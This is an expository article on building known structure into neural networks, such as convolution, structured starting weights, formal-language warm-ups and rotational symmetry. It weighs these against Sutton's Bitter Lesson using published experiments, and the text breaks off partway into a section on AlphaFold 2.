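# Building Known Structure into Neural Networks: Effects on Efficiency and Interpretability

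## What it means to build structure into a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Engineers usually leave most of the network's internal organisation to this tuning, but sometimes people know part of the solution beforehand. They may know something about the task, such as that an object in a photograph stays the same object when it sits further to the left. Or researchers may have found a working mechanism inside a trained network and want the next network to start with it. Building structure into a network means designing it to include such knowledge. "Structure" covers any organisation of the computation that a person can describe, including a pattern of connections, a symmetry or a division into parts with set roles.

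People build structure into a network in the hope of two benefits. Training may become more efficient, because the network doesn't have to learn what its designers already knew. The trained network may also be easier to understand, because the designers specified what at least one part of it does. Either benefit can occur without the other, but people who argue for one often end up claiming both.

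### Networks, training and transformers

A network turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output f(x; θ). The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers together, the weights. A typical layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b),

which means that it multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes each result through a simple bent function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks stack many such layers. The architecture is the plan that people fix before training: how many layers there are, which numbers feed into which, and by what operations. In a fully connected layer every input feeds every output, so a layer that takes 1,000 numbers to 1,000 numbers has a million weights in W alone.

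The loss L(θ) measures how wrong the network is, averaged over the training examples. Training starts from some weights θ₀, usually random ones, and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, and η sets the size of the step. The result depends on the examples and on the inductive bias, which is whatever makes the procedure settle on one solution when several fit the examples equally well. Every learner needs an inductive bias, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points.

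Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small fully connected network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use information from earlier ones. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

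The unit that does the moving is the attention head. At each position j it computes three short vectors, a query q_j, a key k_j and a value v_j, by multiplying the vector there by three learned matrices. For position i it then takes

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),  output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,

where d is the length of the query and, in a language model, the sums run only over position i and those before it. The numbers a_ij are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of values from elsewhere in the text. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a single position in effect copies from there. Since every position meets every earlier one, the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length.

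A transformer already has a fair amount of built-in structure. It applies the same matrices at every position and always computes attention from queries, keys and values. Training determines what each head attends to.

### Three ways to put structure in

A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the options. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose an engineer believes that swapping the inputs should not change the output. For this network, that means w₁ = w₂.

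A hard prior writes the belief into the architecture. The engineer sets

θ = g(φ)

for some fixed function g, usually with fewer numbers in φ than in θ, and trains only φ. In the example g(φ) = (φ, φ): one number fills both places. Whatever the data look like, training cannot pull the two weights apart.

A structured initialisation uses the same function only once, to choose the starting point:

θ₀ = g(φ₀), and then θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) without restriction.

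Training might start with the weights at (1, 1) and leave them free to end anywhere. With plenty of varied examples, this little network's loss has a single lowest point, and the starting weights affect only how soon training reaches it. With one example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent on squared error stops at the fitting pair nearest to where it started. Large networks are nearly always in a situation similar to the second, so their starting weights can affect their final weights. But the starting structure isn't guaranteed to survive training, so somebody has to check whether the trained network still has it.

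Constrained search leaves the weights in their ordinary form and restricts where training may take them. Either the engineer names a set C of acceptable weights and solves

minimise L(θ) subject to θ ∈ C,

for instance by moving θ back to the nearest point of C after each step, or adds a penalty for leaving C:

minimise L(θ) + λR(θ).

R is zero inside C and grows with the distance from it. For the two-weight network, one choice is R(θ) = (w₁ − w₂)². Setting λ = 0 gives plain training, and a very large λ approaches the hard prior. The penalty is useful when no convenient g exists. For example, an engineer may want at most one weight in twenty to be nonzero without knowing which ones. That constraint is hard to write as a formula for θ but easy to penalise. Choosing among a restricted list of candidate networks belongs to the same category.

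Real systems combine these approaches. A designer can fix the division into modules as a hard prior, give one module prepared starting weights, and train the rest without constraints.

### What a smaller space buys, and what it costs

A network with fewer possible solutions should need fewer examples to learn the right one, and the two-weight network illustrates this. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the answers in the training data contain random noise of variance 100. In a linear model, the error that this noise causes in later predictions is roughly the noise variance times the number of free weights, divided by the number of examples N. Two free weights therefore give an error of about 200/N, and one shared weight gives about 100/N. If the engineer is right about the symmetry, the structured network needs half the data for the same accuracy. This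 factor of two holds at every size of data set, although the difference in error approaches zero as N grows.

Now suppose that the engineer is wrong and the true rule is x₁ + 3x₂. The best rule with equal weights is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which has an average squared error of 2, however much data there is. The equal-weight network's total error is therefore about 2 + 100/N, against 200/N for the free network. It still predicts better than the free network up to about fifty examples, but worse beyond that.

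A false prior can therefore look like a good one as long as data are scarce. This is a problem because researchers run experiments on small data sets first, since they cost less.

Two cautions apply when extending this to large networks. First, counting free weights is a sound guide in linear models but a poor one in deep learning, where networks with more weights than examples often predict new cases well. For deep networks, it is more useful to ask how strongly the whole procedure favours the right sort of solution. Second, structure that saves storage and examples does not always save computation. The network with one shared weight stores fewer numbers and needs fewer examples, but it still performs two multiplications for every input, so it saves no arithmetic per example.

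### A world model, a planner and a slot for the goal

The most ambitious structure that anyone proposes to build in is the division of a whole agent into parts. An ordinary trained agent maps a situation s straight to an action, with its knowledge, its foresight and its aims mixed together in one set of weights. The alternative computes

a* = argmax_a U(M(s, a)).

M is the world model, which predicts what follows from a course of action a in situation s. (People also use the phrase for video generators and text simulators, but planning depends on predicting the results of actions.) U fills the goal slot and scores the predicted outcome, and the planner searches for the a with the highest score. In a phone's route-finder, for example, the map and the search stay the same when the user enters a new destination. Ideally a general agent would work the same way, so that replacing U would change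 only what the system pursues. This strong condition fails if training has shaped M to represent only what mattered for one particular U, or if the planner relies on shortcuts that suit one goal but lead to bad plans for others.

One route to such a system is to start from a trained AI and keep part of it. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, supposes that researchers have learned to read and edit the world model of an advanced AI, while its plans and values stay opaque. They could then keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it. With a better theory of how agents work, they could instead write a general-purpose search over the world model by hand, which would give them even more control. A related idea, "retargeting the search", keeps the planner that training produced and changes only its target. Ruthenis suggests looking for a goal among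 the concepts the world model already contains, which might include "human values", corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction), or a faithful reading of what a person meant by an instruction. If all of these fail, people could still study the world model as a source of knowledge, without giving it a goal.

Ruthenis argues that a world model would be readable even if the rest of the system is not, mainly because the planner and many other parts of a mind would have to draw on it. Its contents would therefore need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model. Rules of thumb elsewhere in the system don't need a shared format. The argument also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that efficient learners converge on much the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

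Present networks give only mixed support to the hypothesis of a unified world model, as Ruthenis acknowledges. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it went along with the change when prompted about the tower, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. If the model drew on a single store of facts, the edit should have affected both. Ruthenis thinks the most likely explanation is that interpretability researchers have not yet seen the unified model properly, and that present systems are also too weak to need one. Both claims may be true, but accepting either means that the one relevant experiment no longer counts against the hypothesis. Readers raised other doubts. One pointed out that a world model can hold several overlapping versions of a concept and that training determines which ones, so searching a finished model for good goals may be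 too late. Another expected readable pointers to concepts such as chairs, but saw no comparable method for human values.

Ruthenis has since moved from extracting world models to synthesising standalone ones. The *Research Agenda* of September 2025 sets out the plan and offers bounties to anyone who can find flaws in it. One reader of the agenda thought the plan would require something close to a full solution to program induction, the problem of recovering a program from examples of its behaviour.

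The argument so far is about safety, not about making training more efficient. An early and clear statement of the hope for efficiency comes from a reader's comment on Anthropic's transformer circuits work, which analyzed small transformers to find out what their attention heads do. The commenter guessed that transformers are too general. A fully connected network can in principle do whatever an image network with built-in constraints can do, but it is far harder to train on images. Transformers might likewise be harder to train than some more constrained design that nobody has built yet. The comment sketched one such design, with slots like a processor's registers that would come to hold the subject of a sentence, its verb and so on, so people would know where to look for each role.

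That guess covers both efficiency and interpretability, which need separate evidence. Sharing one weight between two inputs reduces the data a network needs without making the weight any easier or harder to interpret. Conversely, a designer can force a network to pass everything through a row of labelled quantities to make it more interpretable, but lose accuracy. Researchers also disagree about whether such labels accurately describe the quantities. Even the slots in the comment would get their roles from training, so calling one "subject" would be a hypothesis until someone tested it.

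### The bitter lesson

The standing objection to building known structure into networks is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later this approach levels off and even impedes progress, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that puts more computation into search and learning. In 1997, massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern occurred in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning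 continued this shift away from built-in knowledge.

Sutton's essay is less opposed in principle to building in human knowledge than its reputation suggests. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because knowledge-based methods grow complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He credits modern computer vision with using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Those are hard priors built into the network, and convolution expresses a symmetry. This is in tension with a passage a few paragraphs later, where he lists symmetries among the things people should stop building in.

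Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged that point in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that deep learning's success in labelling images depends on a front end that people designed so that the network could recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Making the network learn this too, he says, would take many orders of magnitude more computation, though he gives no measurement to support this. He argues that human ingenuity has only shifted to choosing the architecture, designing the training regime and labelling huge data sets. He also wants the total cost counted, including electricity, and notes that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. Brooks thinks image networks suffer from lacking built-in colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light, and that this is why one network mistook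 a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Nobody in the exchange had tested this by building colour constancy into a network.

The first commenter on Brooks's reply wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions but keeps the correct ones. Both men would need to do this, which in the notation above means making C small while keeping the right θ in it. The commenter added that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

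Both men have since conceded part of the argument. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks grants that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in speech and vision, and that in vision this meant dropping colour constancy, among other things. He still argues, more narrowly, that these successes depended on hand-built preparation of the input. Before a speech recogniser learns from a signal, engineers boost the high frequencies, cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. These techniques go back to what telephone engineers learned about which parts of a voice a listener needs.

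Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but in practice always has been. He called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a Sequoia Capital podcast transcript, he said that nothing is wrong with prior knowledge and that elaborate algorithms are welcome as long as they scale with computation.

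These later statements matter for the proposal of a separate world model and planner because Sutton also divides an agent into parts. He described them to Patel as a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. He wants experience to fill these parts. He would therefore object little to a hand-written search over a learned world model, since search is one of the two methods he says scale without limit, but he would object to a world model that someone has extracted and frozen. Ruthenis concedes that without a policy to gather experience, such a model stays at the level it had when people extracted it. In the 2026 conversation, Sutton also claims that the field has no instance of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allows that somebody may find a counterexample.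 His colleague Khurram Javed immediately narrows the claim to models with abstractions that the system discovered for itself, a necessary qualification because reinforcement learning has had agents that plan with learned models for years.

The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history. Sutton chose cases from fields where the general method had already won, and he never compares a structured and a plain system under equal conditions. The lesson also concerns only performance. A readable network that was somewhat less efficient than an opaque one would not contradict it, and might still be worth having. But the two-weight network shows how the pattern Sutton describes can arise, because a false assumption built into that network helps for the first fifty examples and hurts after that. Anyone who reports a gain at one small size therefore has the burden of showing that it persists at larger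 sizes.

### What counts as evidence

At a minimum, a fair comparison gives the structured and the plain network the same number of parameters, the same data or the same compute. The result can depend on which of these the experimenter holds equal. Networks that share weights, for example, do well when matched on parameter count but less well when matched on compute. Both networks also need the same tuning effort, since designers tend to tune their own network carefully and use the baseline as is.

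Sutton's objection is about how the benefit of built-in structure changes with scale, so a comparison at one size can't settle it. A convenient measure is how many times more compute (or data) the plain network needs to match the structured network's loss, tracked as both grow. In the two-weight case, when the built-in belief was correct, the plain network needed twice as much data at every size. If the multiple falls towards one, plain training eventually finds the structure by itself, and building it in gave the network a head start. If the multiple falls below one, the structure has become a handicap.

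An ablation, the removal of one component, shows whether the gain came from the structure or from something added with it, such as an extra layer or a better training schedule. Deleting the component from a trained network measures how much that network relies on it, while training a new network without the component shows whether it was needed at all. A trained network can rely heavily on a component even when a network trained without it would perform almost as well.

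None of this establishes that the built-in part performs its labelled function, which is what matters for claims about interpretability. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the contents of the part, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected from the label. For a goal slot, this means putting in a new goal and checking that the agent pursues it, has dropped the old one, and navigates as well as it did before. The result is stronger evidence when the people who run the test did not design the network.

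## Convolution, and starting weights that carry structure

Sutton and Brooks disagree about most built-in knowledge, but both say convolution contributed to the success of computer vision. Among hard priors, convolution is also the easiest to experiment on, because every convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected one. Researchers can copy a convolutional network into a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function, then remove the convolutional constraint and see how further training changes the network.

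### From a million weights to nine

A layer that turns a 32 by 32 pixel black-and-white image into another grid of the same size has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Not counting offsets, a fully connected version of this layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, while a convolutional version with a 3 by 3 filter has nine.

Two restrictions account for the difference. Locality makes each output depend only on the pixel in the same place and its immediate neighbours, and sets all other weights to zero. That leaves 8,836 weights, slightly fewer than nine per output because pixels at the edge have fewer neighbours. Weight sharing then makes every output use the same nine numbers, one for each cell of the window. For a single row of pixels, *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) gives the formulas. With inputs x_j and outputs z_i, a fully connected layer computes

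z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j.

A locally connected layer keeps this formula but sets w_ij to zero whenever i and j are more than half a filter's width apart. A convolutional layer also replaces w_ij with w_(i−j), so the weight depends only on the distance and direction from one pixel to the other. In the earlier notation, this is θ = g(φ), with nine numbers in φ and about a million in θ.

The symmetry here is that if an object moves three pixels to the left, the layer's response to it does too. Although each layer is local, a deep enough stack of layers can relate opposite corners of the image, because each additional 3 by 3 layer widens the region that an output depends on by two pixels.

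The computer can skip every multiplication by zero, so locality cuts the arithmetic by a factor of nearly 119. Sharing cuts the number of stored weights by a further factor of 982, but it saves no multiplications, as in the two-weight network.

Locality also improves accuracy more than weight sharing does. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) trained convolutional, locally connected and fully connected versions of the same networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. A network with eight convolutional layers labelled 88.8% of the test images correctly. Accuracy dropped to 86.1% without weight sharing, and to 64.8% without locality as well. For a network with one convolutional layer and ten times as much training, the figures were 87.1%, 85.9% and 78.6%.

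### Releasing a convolutional network during training

Fully connected networks can copy convolutional ones exactly, so their lower accuracy must come from the solutions that training finds. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) investigates when during training the convolutional constraint matters.

They used a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each and a fully connected output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training images, and saved copies of the weights before and during training. They rewrote each copy as the equivalent fully connected network, with every zero and every repeated weight written out. Then they trained each one for another 100 epochs without constraints, so that zeros could become nonzero and repeated weights could take different values.

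The convolutional network reached about 72% on the test images. An ordinary fully connected network of the same size as the released ones, with the usual random starting weights, reached 55% or 57.5% (d'Ascoli and colleagues give both figures). The result of a release depended on its timing:

- Release before any training gave about 62.5%. Those starting weights contained only random filters repeated across the grid, so the convolutional pattern alone closed between a third and a half of the gap.
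- Release after about 20 epochs gave the best result, and it exceeded the final accuracy of the convolutional network.
- Release near the end made almost no difference, because by then the loss was close to its minimum and the weights barely moved.

The constraint was therefore most useful early on, when it kept training away from solutions that fit the training images but generalise poorly.

Released networks kept most of their local structure. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the size of the weights outside the original local windows relative to the size of all the weights, ‖θ_off-local‖ / ‖θ‖. This ratio started at zero in a released network and never rose above 8%, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. Accuracy stayed high while the ratio was small, then fell sharply towards that of the ordinary network.

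The released networks were also somewhat easier to inspect. The weights outside the windows started at zero, so their final values came entirely from training. In the first layer, these weights showed recognisable silhouettes from the images. The silhouettes could not classify anything alone, but they raised accuracy when combined with the local filters. In the ordinary network, the researchers had to subtract the starting weights from the final ones to see even a loose texture.

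The gain over the convolutional network is less certain than the gain over the ordinary one. D'Ascoli and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller after release, and the convolutional network might also have improved if they had switched it to smaller steps at epoch 20. They did get similar results with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and with AlexNet, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. But a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, noted that AlexNet's accuracy of about 40% seemed low. The reviewer also suggested showing that the effect persists under data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. This is a reasonable request because training on shifted copies gives a network some of what convolution builds in. D'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is impractical, because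 the released network can take up several orders of magnitude more memory.

### Recovering locality with a penalty

Neyshabur tried to reach local connections from the opposite direction, starting with random fully connected weights and no information about which pixels are neighbours. The method, called β-LASSO, is a constrained search. Each step computes

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ sign(θ))

and then sets to zero every weight whose absolute value is below βλ. The λ term pulls all weights towards zero at the same rate, so a weight survives only if the data keep pushing it away from zero.

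On CIFAR-10, this rule raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of its locally connected counterpart. Its first layer had fewer nonzero weights than the locally connected network's, and these clustered in small neighbourhoods, often with gaps between them. Adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so spacing the weights out covers a wider area with the same number of them. The rule uses nothing specific to images, so scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would not affect its performance, whereas a convolutional network would lose its advantage.

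Neyshabur left weight sharing for later work, and the mathematics suggests that it is harder to recover. With high probability, test loss exceeds training loss by at most about

√((kb + D) / 2m),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here k is the number of distinct weights, b the bits that store each one, m the number of training examples, and D the number of bits needed to specify which connection uses which weight. For a convolution D is small, because the pattern is so regular. For an arbitrary assignment of a few values to many connections, D can cancel out everything that sharing saves. A penalty that pulls weights towards each other therefore doesn't help unless the sharing also follows a simple pattern.

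The penalty recovered most of the accuracy of local connections but saved no memory or computation, because Neyshabur's implementation still stores and multiplies all the zeros. The resulting accuracy only roughly matched that of convolutional networks from around 2013. In this case, using a known structure took much less memory and computation than searching for one.

### Convolution as a starting point for transformers

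A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them as a language model processes tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, with as few changes to the language architecture as possible. Attention connects every patch to every other. The network adds a position embedding to each patch, a vector that marks its place, but at the start of training these vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn the layout of the image from the training data, which makes it difficult to train on small data sets.

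d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, gave such a network convolutional starting weights. In 10 of its 12 layers, they replaced the attention weights a_ij of each head with a mixture,

a_ij = (1 − σ(λ)) · content_ij + σ(λ) · position_ij.

The content term is ordinary attention. The position term is proportional to exp(−α‖δ_ij − Δ‖²), where δ_ij is the displacement from patch i to patch j, Δ is the displacement at which the head's position term peaks, and α sets how narrow the peak is. With a large α and nine heads, one for each displacement in a 3 by 3 window, the position terms act as a 3 by 3 convolution over patches. The share of attention on position is σ(λ), a number between 0 and 1. The gate λ starts at 1, which makes that share about 73%. Training can then change λ, Δ and α.

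The gate was necessary because a convolutional start without it helped in the first epochs but hurt later, when the large positional scores left the content scores with little effect. This shows that initial structure can hinder a model even when training is free to remove it.

The comparison network was DeiT, a vision transformer with a carefully tuned training recipe. The data came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller subsets so that the total number of images shown stayed the same.

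| Share of ImageNet used | DeiT-S accuracy | ConViT-S accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 |

The two networks are not quite matched. ConViT-S has 27 million weights, compared with 22 million in the other network, and it processes images at about half the speed. In a pair with 86 million weights each, the gain on the full data set was 0.6 points.

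The convolutional start also accounts for only part of the gain. In another pair of models, each with 48 million weights and trained on 10% of the data, DeiT scored 47.8% and ConViT 59.7%. ConViT without the convolutional start scored 56.9%, so the start added 2.8 of the 11.9 points. Most of the rest came from the new layer, which lets attention use relative positions directly. On the full data set, the start added 0.8 points.

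Each head's gate is a single readable number. During training the average gate fell in every layer. It reached zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 continued to rely on position. In the plain DeiT, attention became more local during the first epochs before spreading out again in the upper layers, so a convolutional start was a reasonable guess about how training would proceed. But a head whose gate is zero can still use position, because d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the ordinary position embeddings in the network, and these are available to the content term.

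ConViT requires a new kind of layer. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, kept the standard transformer layers and changed how they start, by imitating a pattern they had noticed in trained vision transformers. In many heads, the product of the query and key matrices resembled a positive multiple of the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product of the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it resembled a negative multiple. They therefore chose starting weights so that

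W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z₁ + 0.7 I and W_V W_out ≈ 0.4 Z₂ − 0.4 I,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are random noise.

When the query-key product is close to the identity, the score between two patches is roughly the dot product of their vectors, so each patch attends mostly to itself and to patches with similar vectors. Trockman and Kolter used sinusoidal position embeddings, wave patterns that give nearby positions similar vectors, so attention starts out local without any explicit convolution. Replacing these with random position embeddings lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 88.7%. The reason for the negative sign is less clear, but Trockman and Kolter suggest it lets the network subtract some patches from others, as an edge detector does.

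On CIFAR-10, the mimetic start, which builds a pattern found in trained networks into a new network's starting weights, raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points across ten network shapes. Copying the attention weights and position embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet worked no better than the formula (91.2% against 91.4%), so the formula seems to capture most of their benefit.

On ImageNet, the gain from the mimetic start depended heavily on the training recipe. With a simple recipe of 150 epochs, it raised a small transformer's accuracy from 67.8% to 71.9%. With DeiT's recipe of 300 epochs, it raised the same transformer's accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7%. The plain network trained with DeiT's recipe did slightly better than the mimetic network trained with the simple one.

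The gains from the mimetic start did not grow when Trockman and Kolter trained on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, although they had expected larger gains on less data, as with ConViT. The mimetic start may help more by making the network easier to optimise than by supplying knowledge about images. It also transferred poorly to language. In GPT-2, an early language model, the two products often had the opposite signs, and on the WikiText-103 benchmark the mimetic start lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, only from 28.9 to 28.2.

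In papers from 2024 and 2025, Zheng and colleagues set the starting weights of vision transformers by solving for query and key matrices whose attention maps approximate convolution filters with a single nonzero cell. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) objects that this structure exists only implicitly, in the interaction of queries and keys, and may not survive training. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports that its starting weights beat both the default and the mimetic ones on five vision transformers, reaching higher accuracy on ImageNet in fewer epochs, but this doesn't show what happens with far more data. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends mimetic initialization to the small fully connected networks between the attention layers.

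### The objection from scale

ConViT's gain shrank from 13 points to 1.5 as the data grew twentyfold, as Sutton's argument implies it should. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already tested plain vision transformers on much larger collections. When trained only on ImageNet, these transformers were a few points less accurate than similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The researchers then trained on JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of their transformers scored 87.8%, compared with 87.5% for a large ResNet trained on the same collection. Training the transformer took about 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

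The comparison matched the data and little else, so these numbers do not establish that convolution had become a handicap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings also affect efficiency. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that others had mostly examined separately, and the resulting convolutional network competed well with the leading vision transformers.

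The most direct reply was *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023). They trained NFNets, a convolutional family from 2021, on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images, without changing the architecture. After fine-tuning, their largest model scored 90.3% on ImageNet using about 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours, and 90.4% with an extra augmentation step. They estimated that a vision transformer scoring 90.2% would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and one scoring 90.45% would take 280,000.

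The match is approximate because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of JFT with 3 billion images, Smith and colleagues estimated the compute from typical training speeds, and NFNets run less well on other chips. Three of the four researchers had helped design NFNets. Still, the test covers a far larger range of data than the earlier ones, and neither architecture clearly leads.

Smith and colleagues say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and compute mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. The plain network needs about as much compute as the structured one (a compute multiple of about 1), so convolution's early advantage wears off. But convolution had not become a handicap even at 4 billion images, which limits the lesson. This is plausible because the assumption that convolution builds in is close to true of photographs.

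This contest, which ran from 2020 to 2023, is over. Researchers who study starting weights in 2026 work mainly on vision transformers, including designs such as Swin that restore some locality by computing attention within small windows. Smith and colleagues pointed to a practical advantage of transformers, which is that similar components can process both images and text. Some researchers now question the structure that remains in transformers. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, examines their division into attention layers and fully connected layers.

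### Starting weights from rule-generated data

Designers build short convolutions over neighbouring tokens into some language models, but nobody knows how to write down starting weights for grammar. Researchers can instead produce them by training a model briefly on artificial data. In pre-pretraining, a model trains first on a formal language, a set of strings defined by an exact rule, and then on ordinary text. This is a structured initialisation in which people choose the rule and training finds the weights.

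*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) compares four formal languages. Three consist of balanced brackets. 1-Dyck has one type of bracket, as in (()()), and k-Dyck has several types that must nest properly, as in ([]). k-Shuffle Dyck lets different types cross, as in ([)], as long as each type balances on its own. In the fourth language, ww, each string is a sequence followed by a copy of itself.

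The bracket languages lowered the later loss on natural text, while ww did not lower it at any length tested, so the benefit depends on the kind of warm-up. k-Shuffle Dyck was the most efficient and gave its best result after 500 updates, or about 30 million tokens. For all the languages that lowered the loss, too much pre-pretraining raised it again. At the best amount, each bracket token replaced more than one token of natural text, so the model reached the same loss with fewer tokens in total. All four languages, including ww, also improved accuracy on grammaticality tests, but a warm-up on ordinary web text did not.

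*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) measures the saving as the number of ordinary tokens a model can skip after the warm-up and still match the performance of a model trained without it. The experiments used at most 20 million rule-generated tokens, then 655 million to 1.6 billion ordinary ones, so the warm-up was at most about 3% of the training data. Small amounts sped up and improved the later training, and larger amounts did not always help more.

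The researchers also transferred only some of the warmed-up layers to find out which ones produced the benefit. For natural language it came mainly from the fully connected layers, and for pure computer code from the attention layers. Mixtures of language and structured data, such as documented code, did best when both were transferred. These results show which layers hold the useful weights, but not what those weights compute. The designers of a ConViT head can state its starting function in one line, but finding out what the bracket training installed requires studying the network afterwards, as with any other trained model. *Procedural Core* (2026) applies the idea to images by taking a vision transformer's starting weights from a small recurrent model trained on abstract data, and what those weights compute also has to be worked out afterwards.

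*Procedural Pretraining* tests models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and uses up to 10 billion tokens. Commercial language models train on trillions of tokens, and ConViT lost most of its advantage after a much smaller increase in data.

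## Rotational symmetry in models of molecules and proteins

Convolution's assumption about photographs is only nearly true, but rotational symmetry holds exactly for molecules because the laws of physics don't depend on which way a molecule faces. In the two-weight network, a correct assumption halved the data that training needed at every size. The designers of several strong models of proteins and molecules have nevertheless left rotational symmetry out of the architecture and relied on training to teach it.

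### What a rotation does to energy and forces

Let x be the positions of a molecule's atoms, g a rotation, and gx the rotated positions. A function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x),

and equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x).

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same (it is invariant) and the forces on its atoms rotate with it (they are equivariant). Suppose a spring of stiffness 1 and natural length 1 joins two atoms at distance r, so the energy is E = ½(r − 1)². With one atom at the origin and the other at (2, 0, 0), the energy is ½ and the force on the outer atom is (−1, 0, 0), which pulls it inwards. A quarter turn moves that atom to (0, 2, 0). The distance is still 2, so the energy is still ½. The force is now (0, −1, 0), which is the old force after the same quarter turn.

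The forces always behave this way if the energy is invariant, because they are its negative gradient, F = −∇E. Differentiating E(gx) = E(x) gives F(gx) = g F(x). A designer can therefore build the symmetry in by computing the energy from distances alone and taking the gradient. Another option is to let the layers carry vectors and restrict how they combine them. For example, a layer can compute

Σ_j φ(r_ij)(x_j − x_i),

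where φ is a learned function of distance. The result turns with the molecule whatever φ is. Such a layer cannot treat the x-coordinate differently from the y-coordinate, just as a convolutional layer cannot treat the left of an image differently from the right.

Data augmentation changes the training data and keeps the architecture the same. Each time training uses a molecule, it applies the same random rotation to the molecule and its correct forces. Any departure from the symmetry then tends to raise the loss. In the two-weight network, adding a copy of every example with its inputs swapped makes the best-fitting weights exactly equal, as sharing one weight would. A deep network trained this way learns the symmetry only approximately, and learning it takes computation.

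### AlphaFold 2's structure module and its replacement

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the protein's sequence of residues. Its network has two stages (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The first, the trunk, compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms and builds a table of information about every pair of residues. The second, the structure module, then places the residues in space.

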